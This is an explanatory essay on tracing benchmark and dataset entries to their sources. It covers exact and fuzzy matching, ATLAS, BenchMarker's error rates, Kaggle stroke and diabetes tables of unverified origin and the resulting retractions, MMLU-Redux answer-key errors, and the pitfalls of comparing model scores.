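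The other search services were less accurate with GPT-5, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67. Searching six collections of training text for the exact question did no better, at 0.52 to 0.56. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the human labels describe the live web and not these collections, but it suggests that an exact search of training text is a poor substitute for a web search.

BenchMarker looks for contamination, not cited sources, so it counts any page that contains the question, whatever the page's date. It found 47% of its TruthfulQA sample online, but TruthfulQA's makers wrote those questions themselves, so the pages are probably copies of the benchmark rather than its sources. BenchMarker's precision of 0.86 measures how reliably it detects that a question is online, not whether the benchmark's makers found the question there.

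To check a citation, the reviewer should search only the cited site and look for a copy that predates the benchmark's release. Leaving the reference answer out of the query can also help. For row 412, the released answer of "46.2 joules" is wrong and probably isn't on the original page, so including it could push that page down the results. A distinctive phrase in quotation marks, such as "2 kg copper block", is a better query.

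### Judging the doubtful cases

Finally, a person reads each remaining pair side by side. The best evidence of copying is a shared detail that two writers would be unlikely to produce independently, such as an odd set of numbers, a spelling mistake or the same wrong options in the same order. The reviewer should also try to explain every difference. Row 412 omits the reference to a table and adds a value for copper, as an editor would do when separating the exercise from its page. A change from 2 kg to 3 kg has no such explanation, so "variant" would be the safer label for that pair.

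Knowing the similarity score can influence this judgement. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, two people labelled the articles in one set of 250 pairs without seeing the scores, and a reviewer can easily do the same. If a second person is available, both should label a shared sample of pairs to see how often they disagree.

The record for each entry should include the source and snapshot, the method that found the match, the score and the reviewer's decision. For row 412, it might give the archived page and exercise number, a Jaccard similarity of 0.56 and the label "same question, edited". For an unmatched entry, the record should list the sources, versions and methods the reviewer tried, because a match can fail for several reasons other than a false citation.

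### ATLAS

Huang and colleagues combined many of these steps in ATLAS, which they built for training datasets, mostly in mathematics. These datasets reuse one another's questions so heavily that their contents were unclear. The team wanted to know where the questions came from, whether any came from benchmarks, and which data improve a model the most.

They started with 13 training datasets and five collections that such datasets draw on. After cleaning the questions, they hashed each one and went through the datasets in order of release. They created a record for each new hash and added any repeats to the existing record. The first dataset in each record is therefore the earliest of these sources to contain that question.

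For questions that exact matching did not resolve, ATLAS used the embedding model Sentence-BERT to find the closest candidates, which the researchers judged case by case. If more than 1% of the examples still had no match, the researchers studied the style and format of those examples for clues to a missing source. They then added likely datasets, reran the matching and discarded any additions that produced no useful matches.

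The paper reports tracing over 99.7% of the 1,450,827 examples to 20 atomic sources, a figure that excludes only the 4,074 examples with no known source. But its own breakdown lists another 6,093 examples separately because they come from datasets first published as benchmarks, so the 20 sources account for 99.3%.

Both percentages measure coverage, not accuracy, because an example with the wrong source still counts as traced. Some of the sources are not very informative. For example, 5,294 examples are labeled "dapo", the name of one of the 13 training datasets, so they were apparently not traced any further back. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the work depended heavily on manual checking. They could trace several of the older branches back only to datasets from about 2014, partly because earlier papers and files have disappeared.

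ATLAS also compared the data with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 copies of test questions, counting only matches with a similarity of at least 90%. This total can count the same test question more than once, because a question can appear in several datasets. Huang and colleagues think they may have missed many copies, as they saw further cases at around 80% similarity, especially multiple-choice questions rewritten as open-ended ones.

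However, questions with a similarity above 90% are not always interchangeable. In one pair, with a similarity of 0.9002, a character called Sir Alex plays a number game on a row of nine cells. One version asks for the greatest possible number of moves as a formula in n. The other fixes the final number at 2⁴⁰, adds a genie who plays no part in the solution, and has the answer 200,293,447. The formula gives this number for n = 40, so one version almost certainly derives from the other, but the answer to each version would be wrong for the other.

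ATLAS's methods would work for a benchmark, but a reviewer checking cited sources would need to use them differently. Huang and colleagues could add datasets until nearly every example had a match, while a reviewer checking the invented paper's account has to test the three sources the paper names. If 200 rows match only after the reviewer adds a fourth source, that shows where those questions may have come from but doesn't confirm the paper's account. Older copies elsewhere, which ATLAS looks for, don't matter as long as the cited source had the question when the benchmark's makers copied it.

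ATLAS matched entries in training datasets, which copy many questions from one another, so a benchmark of hand-picked and edited exercises will probably have a lower match rate. But such a benchmark is also far smaller. ATLAS's 1% limit allowed about 14,500 unmatched examples, while the same limit would allow only ten in the invented benchmark, few enough for a person to investigate individually.

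## What a match or a failed match proves

Suppose a reviewer takes the invented benchmark through all ten steps and matches 870 of its 1,000 rows: 260 in the repository, 480 in the earlier dataset and 130 on the website. A matched row can still be a bad question, and most of the ways a match can fail are innocent, so this result doesn't show that 87% of the benchmark is sound or that 13% is suspect.

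### What a match leaves open

If row 412 matches an exercise on an archived page, the exercise was on that page when the archive captured it. The reference answer can still be wrong, as it is for this row.

The selection can also be unfair, for example if all 260 repository matches are questions that a particular model tends to get wrong. A reviewer who knows which questions the team took can test for this. Suppose a model answers 70% of the repository's 5,000 questions correctly, but only 50% of the 260. On a random draw of 260, its score should usually fall within 6 points of 70%. Even if the model got all 40 of the missing repository rows right, it would score only 57% on the full 300, so the team almost certainly didn't choose at random. Whether that is a fault depends on the paper, since a stated rule to keep only hard questions would explain the gap.

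A match also doesn't show who copied from whom. A page older than the benchmark can't have been copied from it, but the exercise in both may come from the same textbook. If the page misprints "copper" as "cooper" and the release repeats the mistake, the benchmark's makers probably used that page or a copy of it, unless the textbook has the same misprint. Differences between the two versions can also suggest the direction of copying. In row 412, the release gives a value for copper in place of the page's table. An editor had a reason to make that change, but somebody copying from the release would have had to delete the number and supply a table.

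### Five explanations for a failed match

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The source changed or disappeared | An archived copy or earlier commit contains the question | A complete snapshot from the time of copying lacks it |
| The makers rewrote the entry | A question at the source has the same numbers or the same wrong options | Nothing at the source poses a similar problem |
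| The search missed it | A person finds the question by hand | The search finds nearly all known matches in a test |
| The citation is wrong | An older copy turns up in a source that the paper doesn't name | Similar rows match the cited source |
| Somebody invented the entry | Drafts, the log of a model's output or the makers' own account | A copy from before the makers began work |

An "invented" question may be fraudulent, but the makers may also have written it themselves, or had a model write it, and then forgotten to label it.

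The more true matches a search misses, the less likely a failed match is to mean that the cited source is wrong. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 rows come from their cited sources, 50 don't, and the search never produces a false match. If the search finds 56% of the rows it should, the rate for the web search that Balepur and colleagues tested, it will miss 418 of the 950. Only 50 of the 468 failures, or 11%, then involve a wrong source. If it finds 95%, those 50 make up about half of the failures.

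It therefore makes sense to test the search before doubting the citation. The reviewer can take 50 questions from the repository, edit them roughly as the makers seem to have done, and count how many the search still finds. If it misses 20 of the 50, a failed match on a real row is only weak evidence against the citation. The test is only as good as the reviewer's guess about the makers' edits.

The reviewer can also learn more from failed matches by examining them together. According to the paper's totals, the unmatched rows should include 40 from the repository, 20 from the earlier dataset and 70 from the website. If about 70 of them concern optics, and the website now has no optics chapter, its owners have probably deleted one. If the unmatched rows cover the same subjects as the matched ones but have a different style, editing is more likely. If the reviewer could search the whole website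 and none of the 200 website rows had matched, they would first suspect a wrong citation.

A match can fail because a file path is wrong, even when the data is intact. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of Gait Mat and Multisensor Biomechanical Features for Knee Osteoarthritis*, an audit of a public dataset for detecting the disease, reports 14 wrong file paths. The sensor readings were unaffected, but a program that followed the paths could have failed to find them or paired a label with the wrong file. The audit's more serious finding was an exact match between two recordings from a pressure-sensing insole that were in opposite diagnostic classes.

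A benchmark's makers may be able to settle a doubtful case if they kept records. In September 2026, a medical journal's editor retracted a review of data-extraction tools after a reader raised concerns. The *Retraction* of Khalpey, Rorvig and colleagues (2026) states that seven of the review's 21 studies had no cited source and that the authors couldn't identify them. The authors accepted these findings but wanted to correct the review instead of retracting it. The editor did not call the seven studies invented, and the notice doesn't establish whether they exist.

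Some rows will remain unresolved, and the reviewer should record them only as "no match found". *Learning behavior, student engagement, and academic performance in learning analytics* uses similarly careful wording for a set of 14,003 student records from the hosting site Kaggle. The documentation doesn't identify the institution or the collection dates, and the researchers call the origin unverified. They don't claim that the records represent 14,003 students, and they don't call the data synthetic, because they have no evidence that it is.

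### Checking a sample

Checking every row by hand takes a long time, so a reviewer may prefer to check a random sample. Suppose all 60 rows in such a sample match. If a share p of the whole benchmark has no match, the chance of this result is approximately

(1 − p)^60

If 5% of the rows had no match, the probability of finding a match for every sampled row would be 0.046, and it would be lower if more rows had no match. A reviewer who matches every sampled row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the unmatched share is below about 5%.

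If all n sampled entries match, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p at about 3/n. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The limit is about 10% for a sample of 30 and 1% for a sample of 300. The rule applies only if there are no failures. One failure in a sample of 60 raises the limit from about 5% to about 7.7%.

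The reviewer must draw the rows at random rather than take the first 60, because the makers may have sorted the file by source or difficulty. A limit for the whole benchmark can also hide a problem in one part of it. Only about 12 of 60 random rows would come from the website, and even if all 12 matched, up to 22% of the website rows could have no match. The reviewer can't draw 60 website rows instead, because the release has no column that identifies them.

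The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer judges every row correctly. That is reasonable when a person reads both texts side by side, but not when a program does the matching.

### Correcting for the matcher's mistakes

Two numbers describe a matcher's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of questions at the source that the matcher finds. Specificity is the share of questions absent from the source that it correctly leaves unmatched. If the true share of questions at the source is t, the matcher will report

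observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The first part counts correct matches and the second counts false ones. Solving for t gives

t = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Balepur and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity for BenchMarker, their tool for finding benchmark questions online, but both follow from their other results. Sensitivity is the same as recall, which was 0.56. In their test sample, 54% of the questions were online, so correct flags made up about 30% of the sample. Precision was 0.86, so false flags made up about another 5%. The remaining 46% of the questions were not online, and the tool wrongly flagged about 11% of them, so its specificity was about 0.89.

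If BenchMarker flags 40% of a benchmark's questions, the formula gives a corrected share of (0.40 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.56 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.29/0.45, or about 64%. The tool would correctly flag 56% of that 64% (36% of all questions) and wrongly flag 11% of the remaining 36% (4% of all questions), which adds up to the observed 40%. The correction adjusts only the total and doesn't identify which questions the tool missed.

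The same calculation for four benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues examined shows why nobody should apply it automatically.

| Benchmark | Share flagged as online | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 80% |
| MMLU | 45% | 76% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 29% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | −24% |

The correction gives HellaSwag, in which models choose the likeliest continuation of a short text, a negative share, which is impossible. If BenchMarker wrongly flagged 11% of absent questions in every benchmark, it should have flagged at least 11% of the questions in HellaSwag. It flagged almost none, so its false-match rate there must be much lower. The corrected figures for the other three benchmarks look plausible, but they rest on the same doubtful assumption.

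BenchMarker's accuracy in detecting online questions varies considerably across datasets, with an average of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.15. One reason may be that exam questions often appear on flashcard and tutoring sites, which a search service may cover better or worse than other pages. The owner of the search service can also change its results at any time.

Balepur and colleagues ran the tool first, then took up to ten flagged and up to ten unflagged questions from each dataset for each type of flaw. This gave them enough examples of both kinds, but selecting questions by whether the tool flagged them can distort sensitivity and specificity. The shares of flagged and unflagged questions that were online, 86% and about 37%, should be less distorted. For a benchmark with 40% flagged, these shares give an estimate of 0.40 × 0.86 + 0.60 × 0.37, or about 57% online instead of 64%.

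Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since the sensitivity was estimated from only about 123 online questions. The 95% range for the sensitivity is roughly 0.47 to 0.65. That range alone would put the corrected share between about 54% and 80%.

These numbers also apply to a search of the whole web, while a reviewer checking a citation searches only one repository or site. It is better to draw perhaps 50 matched and 50 unmatched rows from the benchmark, search for them by hand, and use the share of each group found at the source.

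### Two health datasets of unknown origin

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research and practice*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two tables of patient data on Kaggle, one for predicting stroke and one for predicting diabetes. They chose these tables because researchers used them widely although their origins were unclear.

The team checked both tables against nine items about the origin of data from the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where three of the team work. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how the data was collected.

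According to a Russian news report on the study, *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026), the person who uploaded the stroke table warned that its source was private and that people should use the table for teaching, not research. The uploader of the diabetes table attributed it to several healthcare providers but refused to name them.

The researchers had no source to compare against, so they looked for patterns that would be odd in real patient records. The table lists some of the patterns Хусаинов describes, and the last column suggests how each could have arisen in real data. These suggestions are not findings of the study.

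| Dataset | Pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke, 5,110 rows | Glucose levels change abruptly after a certain group of patient numbers | Somebody joined records from two clinics |
| Stroke | No patient is older than 82 | Somebody capped the ages to protect privacy |
| Stroke | Only 0.3% of values are missing, nearly all of them for body mass index | Somebody removed incomplete records |
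| Diabetes, 100,000 rows | 6,939 rows are exact duplicates | Somebody merged overlapping files |
| Diabetes | Almost 30,000 patients have a body mass index between 27 and 28 | Somebody filled gaps with an average |

*Dataset statistics*, an automated profile of what appears to be the same stroke table, confirms one of these figures. It lists 5,110 rows, 12 columns and 201 missing values, so 0.3% of the 61,320 values are missing.

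Each pattern alone is weak evidence, but together they make it hard to accept the tables as ordinary patient records without an explanation, and nobody has provided one. Gibson and colleagues suspect that somebody simulated, altered or fabricated the data, but Хусаинов notes that they can't prove it. In their published work, Gibson and colleagues conclude only that they could not verify that either dataset is authentic, so researchers and doctors should not rely on the data.

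Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had by then built prediction models on one or both of the tables. Three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reported that another 11 were available as computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online at the time.

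Some of the studies named a source for the stroke table, but they named different ones. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* lists clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization and records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, thinks most of these claims are lies. Some may have been copied from elsewhere without being checked. A stated source is weak evidence of where a file came from if other users of the same file name incompatible sources and none can document theirs.

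### The defence that everybody uses the data

When critics raised concerns about one stroke paper, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. In July 2026, a preprint gave a similar justification, that the dataset had been widely adopted and used in more than 100 articles. That number came from the work in which Barnett and his colleagues had warned about the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

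Wide use would support a dataset's authenticity if its users had independently checked its origin, but here they apparently hadn't. Хусаинов reports that across the 125 studies, authors supplied only about 7% of the information about origins that the checklist calls for. Twenty-five papers that rely on the same upload only repeat one unverified claim. Graham Walker, whose company builds clinical decision tools, described the failure similarly in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Medical Republic: "Each layer assumed the previous one had done the work."

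The defence is stronger for research on methods. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not for use as primary evidence in medical research. Researchers can compare two programs on an artificial table, as long as nobody presents the results as accuracy on patients. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* treats its 1,000 public records as a benchmark for methods because its authors couldn't tell whether the records were real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic. Even then, the method that does best on an artificial table may not do best on real records.

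About 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, according to The Medical Republic.

### The retractions

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables, according to QUT. The editors of *Scientific Reports* explained their reasoning in four notices. In April, they wrote in the retraction notes for El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) and Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) that the authors could not provide more information about the stroke data's provenance or accuracy. In the later retraction notes for Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) and Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues (2026), they wrote that nobody could confirm the data's provenance and validity. The Karpagam note also covers the diabetes table.

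The editors withdrew these papers because they no longer had confidence in the results, which placed the burden of proof on the authors. They did not call the data fabricated in any of the notices. Hassan and all four co-authors disagreed with the retraction of their paper, Sheela Lavanya and one co-author disagreed with theirs, and El-Geneedy's co-authors were divided.

A claim about stroke risk depends on the patients being real, and readers can't check the records without knowing their source. An unknown source doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it is a stronger reason to discard a table of patient records than to discard a physics exercise like row 412, whose answer anyone can recalculate.

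### The stroke photographs

Kaggle has not removed the stroke table. It removed a different dataset, "Facial droop and facial paralysis image", which contained photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Its creator described it as 1,024 images of different patients, but Barnett spotted Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie among them, each more than once.

Photographs can be easier to trace than rows of numbers because a search engine can look for copies of a picture. Barnett used a reverse image search to match four of the dataset's photographs to a paper published years earlier in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The match identified a probable source for those four and showed that they were mislabeled, because they were pictures of Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis. It did not show where the other photographs came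 from.

Barnett told Kaggle that the photograph collection was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle didn't remove it until the dental journal complained about copyright. It was gone by July 2026. The removal is therefore not evidence about whether the photographs showed stroke patients, nor is the stroke table's continued presence evidence that its patients are real. The photographs' page now returns an error with no explanation, so a reader who follows an old citation can't tell why the data disappeared.

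Researchers can limit this problem by keeping what they downloaded. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, which uses another stroke dataset from Kaggle, advises users to save the file, its licence, the date of access and a hash when the site offers no fixed version. A saved copy would let a reviewer repeat the image search after the original disappeared, although sharing the photographs could breach the same copyright.

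These cases don't show how common such datasets are, because Gibson and Barnett picked them for their apparent problems. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. If the team draws them at random and finds no such problems, the rule of three would put the share of problematic datasets on the site below about 3%.

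## Tracing MMLU questions to check the answer key

MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them from freely available online sources, and the release probably has no source field. A team of experts later searched for the original questions and used what they found to check the answer key.

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of the questions, 100 drawn at random from each subject. They published the experts' verdicts beside the original questions in a dataset called MMLU-Redux.

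### How the experts checked a question

An expert first judged whether the question was clear, then whether the options were clear. If both were, the expert worked out how many options were correct and compared the result with MMLU's key.

If a web search found an exact copy of the question and its options on a credible site, the experts looked at the answer given there but could overrule both it and MMLU's. If they found no copy, they looked for evidence in textbooks or on the websites of governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization. They marked a question "expert" if they were still unsure.

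Besides its source column, the dataset has columns for the type of error, a suggested answer and the likely cause of the mistake. The team left MMLU's own answers unchanged, so users have to filter out the faulty questions themselves.

| Error type | Typical case | Estimated share of MMLU | In 100 virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | It refers to an earlier question | 2.47% | 14 |
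| Unclear options | One option has been split in two | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct answer | The right option is missing | 0.62% | 4 |
| Several correct answers | Two options mean the same | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong key | The source's answer is B and MMLU's is C | 1.42% | 33 |
| Any error | | 6.49% | 57 |

Wrong answer keys are the main problem in virology, but they make up less than a quarter of the errors in MMLU as a whole. Virology has a far higher error rate than the next two subjects, Logical Fallacies (26%) and College Chemistry (25%). The experts found no errors in nine subjects.

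The experts found 338 faulty questions, or 5.9% of the 5,700. The estimate of 6.49% is higher because it weights each subject by its size. Professional Law has 1,534 questions, and 18 of the 100 the experts checked were faulty, so this one sample accounts for about 30% of the estimate. The paper's text also includes a figure of more than 9%, which doesn't match its table and may be left over from an earlier version that covered 30 subjects.

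Three annotators labelled the same questions in five subjects. Their agreement on whether a question was faulty, measured by Cohen's kappa, was a perfect 1.0 for Formal Logic and 0.95 for College Chemistry, but only 0.67 for Virology and 0.64 for Human Sexuality. Because the verdicts depend partly on judgement, another group of experts might well arrive at a Virology figure quite different from 57%.

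### What the originals revealed

The College Chemistry questions came from textbooks and from exams such as the GRE, a US graduate school admission test. When an original question ran over several lines, part of it had often become option A, and the original option D had been lost. Some exam questions had five options, and the conversion to four had removed the fifth, which was the correct one. A chemist could tell from MMLU's version alone that none of the options was right, but would need the original to learn which answer was missing and why. Some keys differ from the source's answer, and checking the original did not explain why.

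Most of the virology questions came from the student resources for a textbook, *Human Virology*. Many of the questions with wrong keys are easy, such as what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers were garbled during extraction. This is plausible, since a textbook is unlikely to get so many easy questions wrong, but they don't report how many of the 33 wrong keys differ from the textbook's answers. If the extraction was at fault, repeating it could also correct mistakes in the 66 virology questions that nobody rechecked, which an expert without the textbook's answers would have to check one by one.

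Some questions had lost their context. One entry in Logical Fallacies gives an argument that Timothy is inedible because he is spoiled, but no question. In the original, it was one of a set of arguments under an instruction to name the fallacy in each. Several Security Studies questions use abbreviations such as "TNC" that earlier questions in the textbook had defined, and a medical question originally came with a photograph.

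An econometrics question asks about "the VAR model of equation 16" without giving the equation. The omission is obvious from the question itself, but filling in the equation requires the source.

A source can also be wrong. Most of the faulty Formal Logic questions came from the Oxford Learning Link website. In one question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked incorrect, although the two are equivalent. Gema and colleagues rule out faulty extraction as the cause, so the mistakes were apparently already on the website. A reviewer who only compared the key with the source would have approved these questions, which is a good reason to let the experts overrule the source.

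Finding the original version of a question may not settle the answer if it depends on outside facts. The experts had to look up almost every question in Global Facts, using Our World in Data for 18 and the Pew Research Center for 15. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, Our World in Data supported MMLU's answer, but a survey by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, contradicted it.

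Gema and colleagues don't report how many questions the experts traced to their original source. They attribute all the electrical engineering questions to one website, Electrical4U, but could not find several of the philosophy questions anywhere. Counting the filled cells in the dataset's source column would give a rough total, although some may cite pages that support an answer but aren't where the question came from. They also don't separate the errors the experts noticed unaided from those they found only by checking the source, so readers can't tell how much the tracing helped.

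### Do the errors change the ranking of models?

Gema and colleagues argue that flawed questions affect models' scores. For ten models and five subjects, they compared the overall score with the score on only the questions that experts judged sound. Some differences are large. In Human Sexuality, a preview version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 0.40 to 0.95, while GPT-4 falls from 0.91 to 0.43.

Removing faulty questions can't produce these changes. Human Sexuality has 131 questions, of which the experts checked 100 and judged 83 sound. Gemini's score of 0.95 on those 83 means 79 right answers, but its score of 0.40 on all 131 means only 52. Even if all 52 were among the sound questions, its second score could be no higher than 0.63. GPT-4's scores are also incompatible, since they mean about 12 wrong answers on the full set but 47 on the 83 sound questions alone. If the overall scores cover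 only the 100 checked questions, the mismatch is worse.

College Chemistry allows a cleaner check because it has exactly 100 questions and the experts reviewed all of them. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.53 means 53 right answers, but its score of 0.76 on the 75 sound questions means 57 right answers.

The two columns must therefore come, at least in part, from different runs. The overall scores are from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models with standardised prompts. Gema and colleagues name HELM's release of 15 May 2024 as the source of their model predictions, but their table includes a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 20 June. They don't explain the extreme scores. A content filter may have blocked many replies about sex in one of the runs, since the same models have ordinary scores in the other four subjects.

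The ranks are not comparable either. Those in the first column go as low as 56th, evidently among all the models on the leaderboard, while those in the second go only to 10th. The paper's example is Llama 3.1 405B, which rises from 16th to first in Virology, but among the ten models in the table it rises from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the best of the ten models answered just three more of them correctly than the worst (40 against 37).

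Errors in the answer key may still change rankings, but a fair test would score the same run of each model twice, with and without the faulty questions. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) describes a leaderboard that publishes every raw prompt and prediction, so anyone could do this for MMLU.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a test of this kind on medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions, mostly ones that leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models had missed, and flagged 125. With those removed, every model scored two or three points higher, and the ranking stayed the same except that one of two tied DeepSeek models moved ahead of the other. This suggests that a faulty key can lower all the models' scores without much changing their ranking, though the result may not hold for MMLU.

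Gema and colleagues also found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones. They take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised MMLU's answers. A simpler explanation may be that most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several correct answers (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), so a model can match the key by answering correctly.

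### Agreement between models

A newer way of checking MMLU's key compares it with models' answers rather than with sources. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They looked for questions on which all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

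EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports 69 disputed questions. Yue and Vance resolved 63 of them, and the key was wrong in every case. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the other.

One of the 69 questions is about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. In the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the standard textbook answer because GDP counts only domestic production.

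MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys for 34 of the 69 questions, and Yue and Vance found 29 more errors among the other 35. The method therefore produces few false alarms, but it misses many errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, and all 12 models answered against the original key on only 34 of these. Relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

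Requiring all the models to agree on an answer can miss a wrong key if even one model disagrees. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with similar accuracy still often disagree. A looser rule catches more wrong keys but is less reliable. In *From Small to Large*, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve had missed according to the key. The auditor flagged 59 of the 94 and chose the models' answer on 45. The auditor is also a language model, so it may share some of their mistakes.

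Models can also all agree on a wrong answer. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about published texts, such as EU laws and internet standards, that were later officially corrected. All five gave the corrected version on six questions and the erroneous version on three. The questions were chosen because a wrong version was in circulation, so three wrong out of nine unanimous answers is not a typical error rate. The result does show that models can agree because they learned from the same faulty text, and here only the official correction reveals the mistake.

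Sources and agreement between models are therefore good at detecting different faults.

| Fault | Agreement between models | The original source |
|---|---|---|
| The key changed during copying | Detects it if the models know the answer | Detects it and shows where it happened |
| The source's own answer is wrong | Detects it if the models know better | Misses it, since key and source match |
| The correct option is missing | May miss it, since the models can split over the rest | Supplies the missing option |
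| Several options are correct | May miss it, since some models can side with the key | Gives the author's intended answer, which may not be the only right one |
| Part of the question is missing | May miss it, since the models can guess the same way | Supplies the missing part |
| The models share a false belief | Wrongly accuses the key | Can clear the key |

Checking agreement would reveal the wrong unit in row 412 of the invented benchmark within minutes, but a reviewer would still need the worked solution to judge whether other answers from the same website were likely to have the same error.

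Checking model agreement takes little effort and doesn't require a source, so a reviewer can do it first to choose which questions to trace. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The researchers checked every question that at most one model answered correctly against the original exam materials. They confirmed two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image or on another question.

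*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour. Its method uses the probabilities that models give to each option, and is meant to help human reviewers decide which questions to check first. It is not intended to find every fault. The check against MMLU-Redux was small, with only 9 faulty questions among the 373 that the two sets shared.

Checking the original exam can also show that an answer key that looks wrong is right. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) draws on official Taiwanese exams, which sometimes reuse a question. A program compared 31,312 groups of repeated questions and found 27 in which the official answers seemed to conflict. When the researchers read the full exam papers, they found that 14 of these conflicts came from figures missing from the extracted text, such as two different heart traces under the same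 wording. Another nine came from differences in spacing or punctuation, and two more from rewritten options and a missing case description. Only two were real conflicts between the official keys.

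## What untraceable entries do to comparisons between models

Suppose model A matches the invented benchmark's answer key on 720 of the 1,000 entries and model B matches it on 690. If both runs used the same file, instructions and scoring code, A did better than B on that file, regardless of what a reviewer later learns about the physics website.

The conditions that must stay the same depend on what is being compared. According to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), a comparison between models should hold everything except the model fixed. A comparison between agents, which combine a model with tools and a program that directs it, can let each team bring its own tools under common rules. The result then applies to the whole agent and doesn't show which model is better.

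Even on a fixed file, one run per model may not be enough to rank the models, because they usually choose their words partly at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With 1,000 such questions, this randomness alone would give the gap between two models' scores a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so A's 3-point lead could be luck. Averaging ten runs per model would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.6 points.

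Readers usually want to conclude more than this, perhaps by comparing A with a model in another paper or claiming that A is better at physics. These conclusions depend on which questions are in the file and how they got there.

### Different questions under one name

Two papers can report results on the same benchmark but test models on different questions. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, note that many studies use only part of a dataset, and that researchers often compare the results anyway. They cite an analysis of 212 papers that classed the comparisons in 79.3% of them as unfair. They don't say how many were unfair because of different subsets, so 79.3% is only an upper limit on the share with that problem.

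Scores from different subsets of a benchmark can still be compared if the subsets were drawn at random. If two teams each draw 300 questions at random from the repository of 5,000, a score of about 70% has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 3.7 points. Miller points out that an analyst can test such a difference even though the questions differ. Here it would have to exceed about 7 points to be significant. But if one team kept only the hard questions, error bars can't correct for the difference in difficulty.

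Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it "silent subsetting" when a paper reports a partial test as a full one. Even a small omission can change a model's score. A model that solved 334 of the 477 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI ran would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Published scores for a single model can differ by more than that. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on a method for training open models, lists three scores for the same version of a Qwen model on AIME 25, a mathematics competition: 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48. The competition has 30 questions, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one question. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores 58.29 on the Multi-challenge benchmark in an NVIDIA report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. The gap could come from the questions, the harness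 or the settings, and the scores alone don't show which. In its own comparisons, *Rufus-Air* leaves out every score that came without a benchmark version, even if the model's developer published it.

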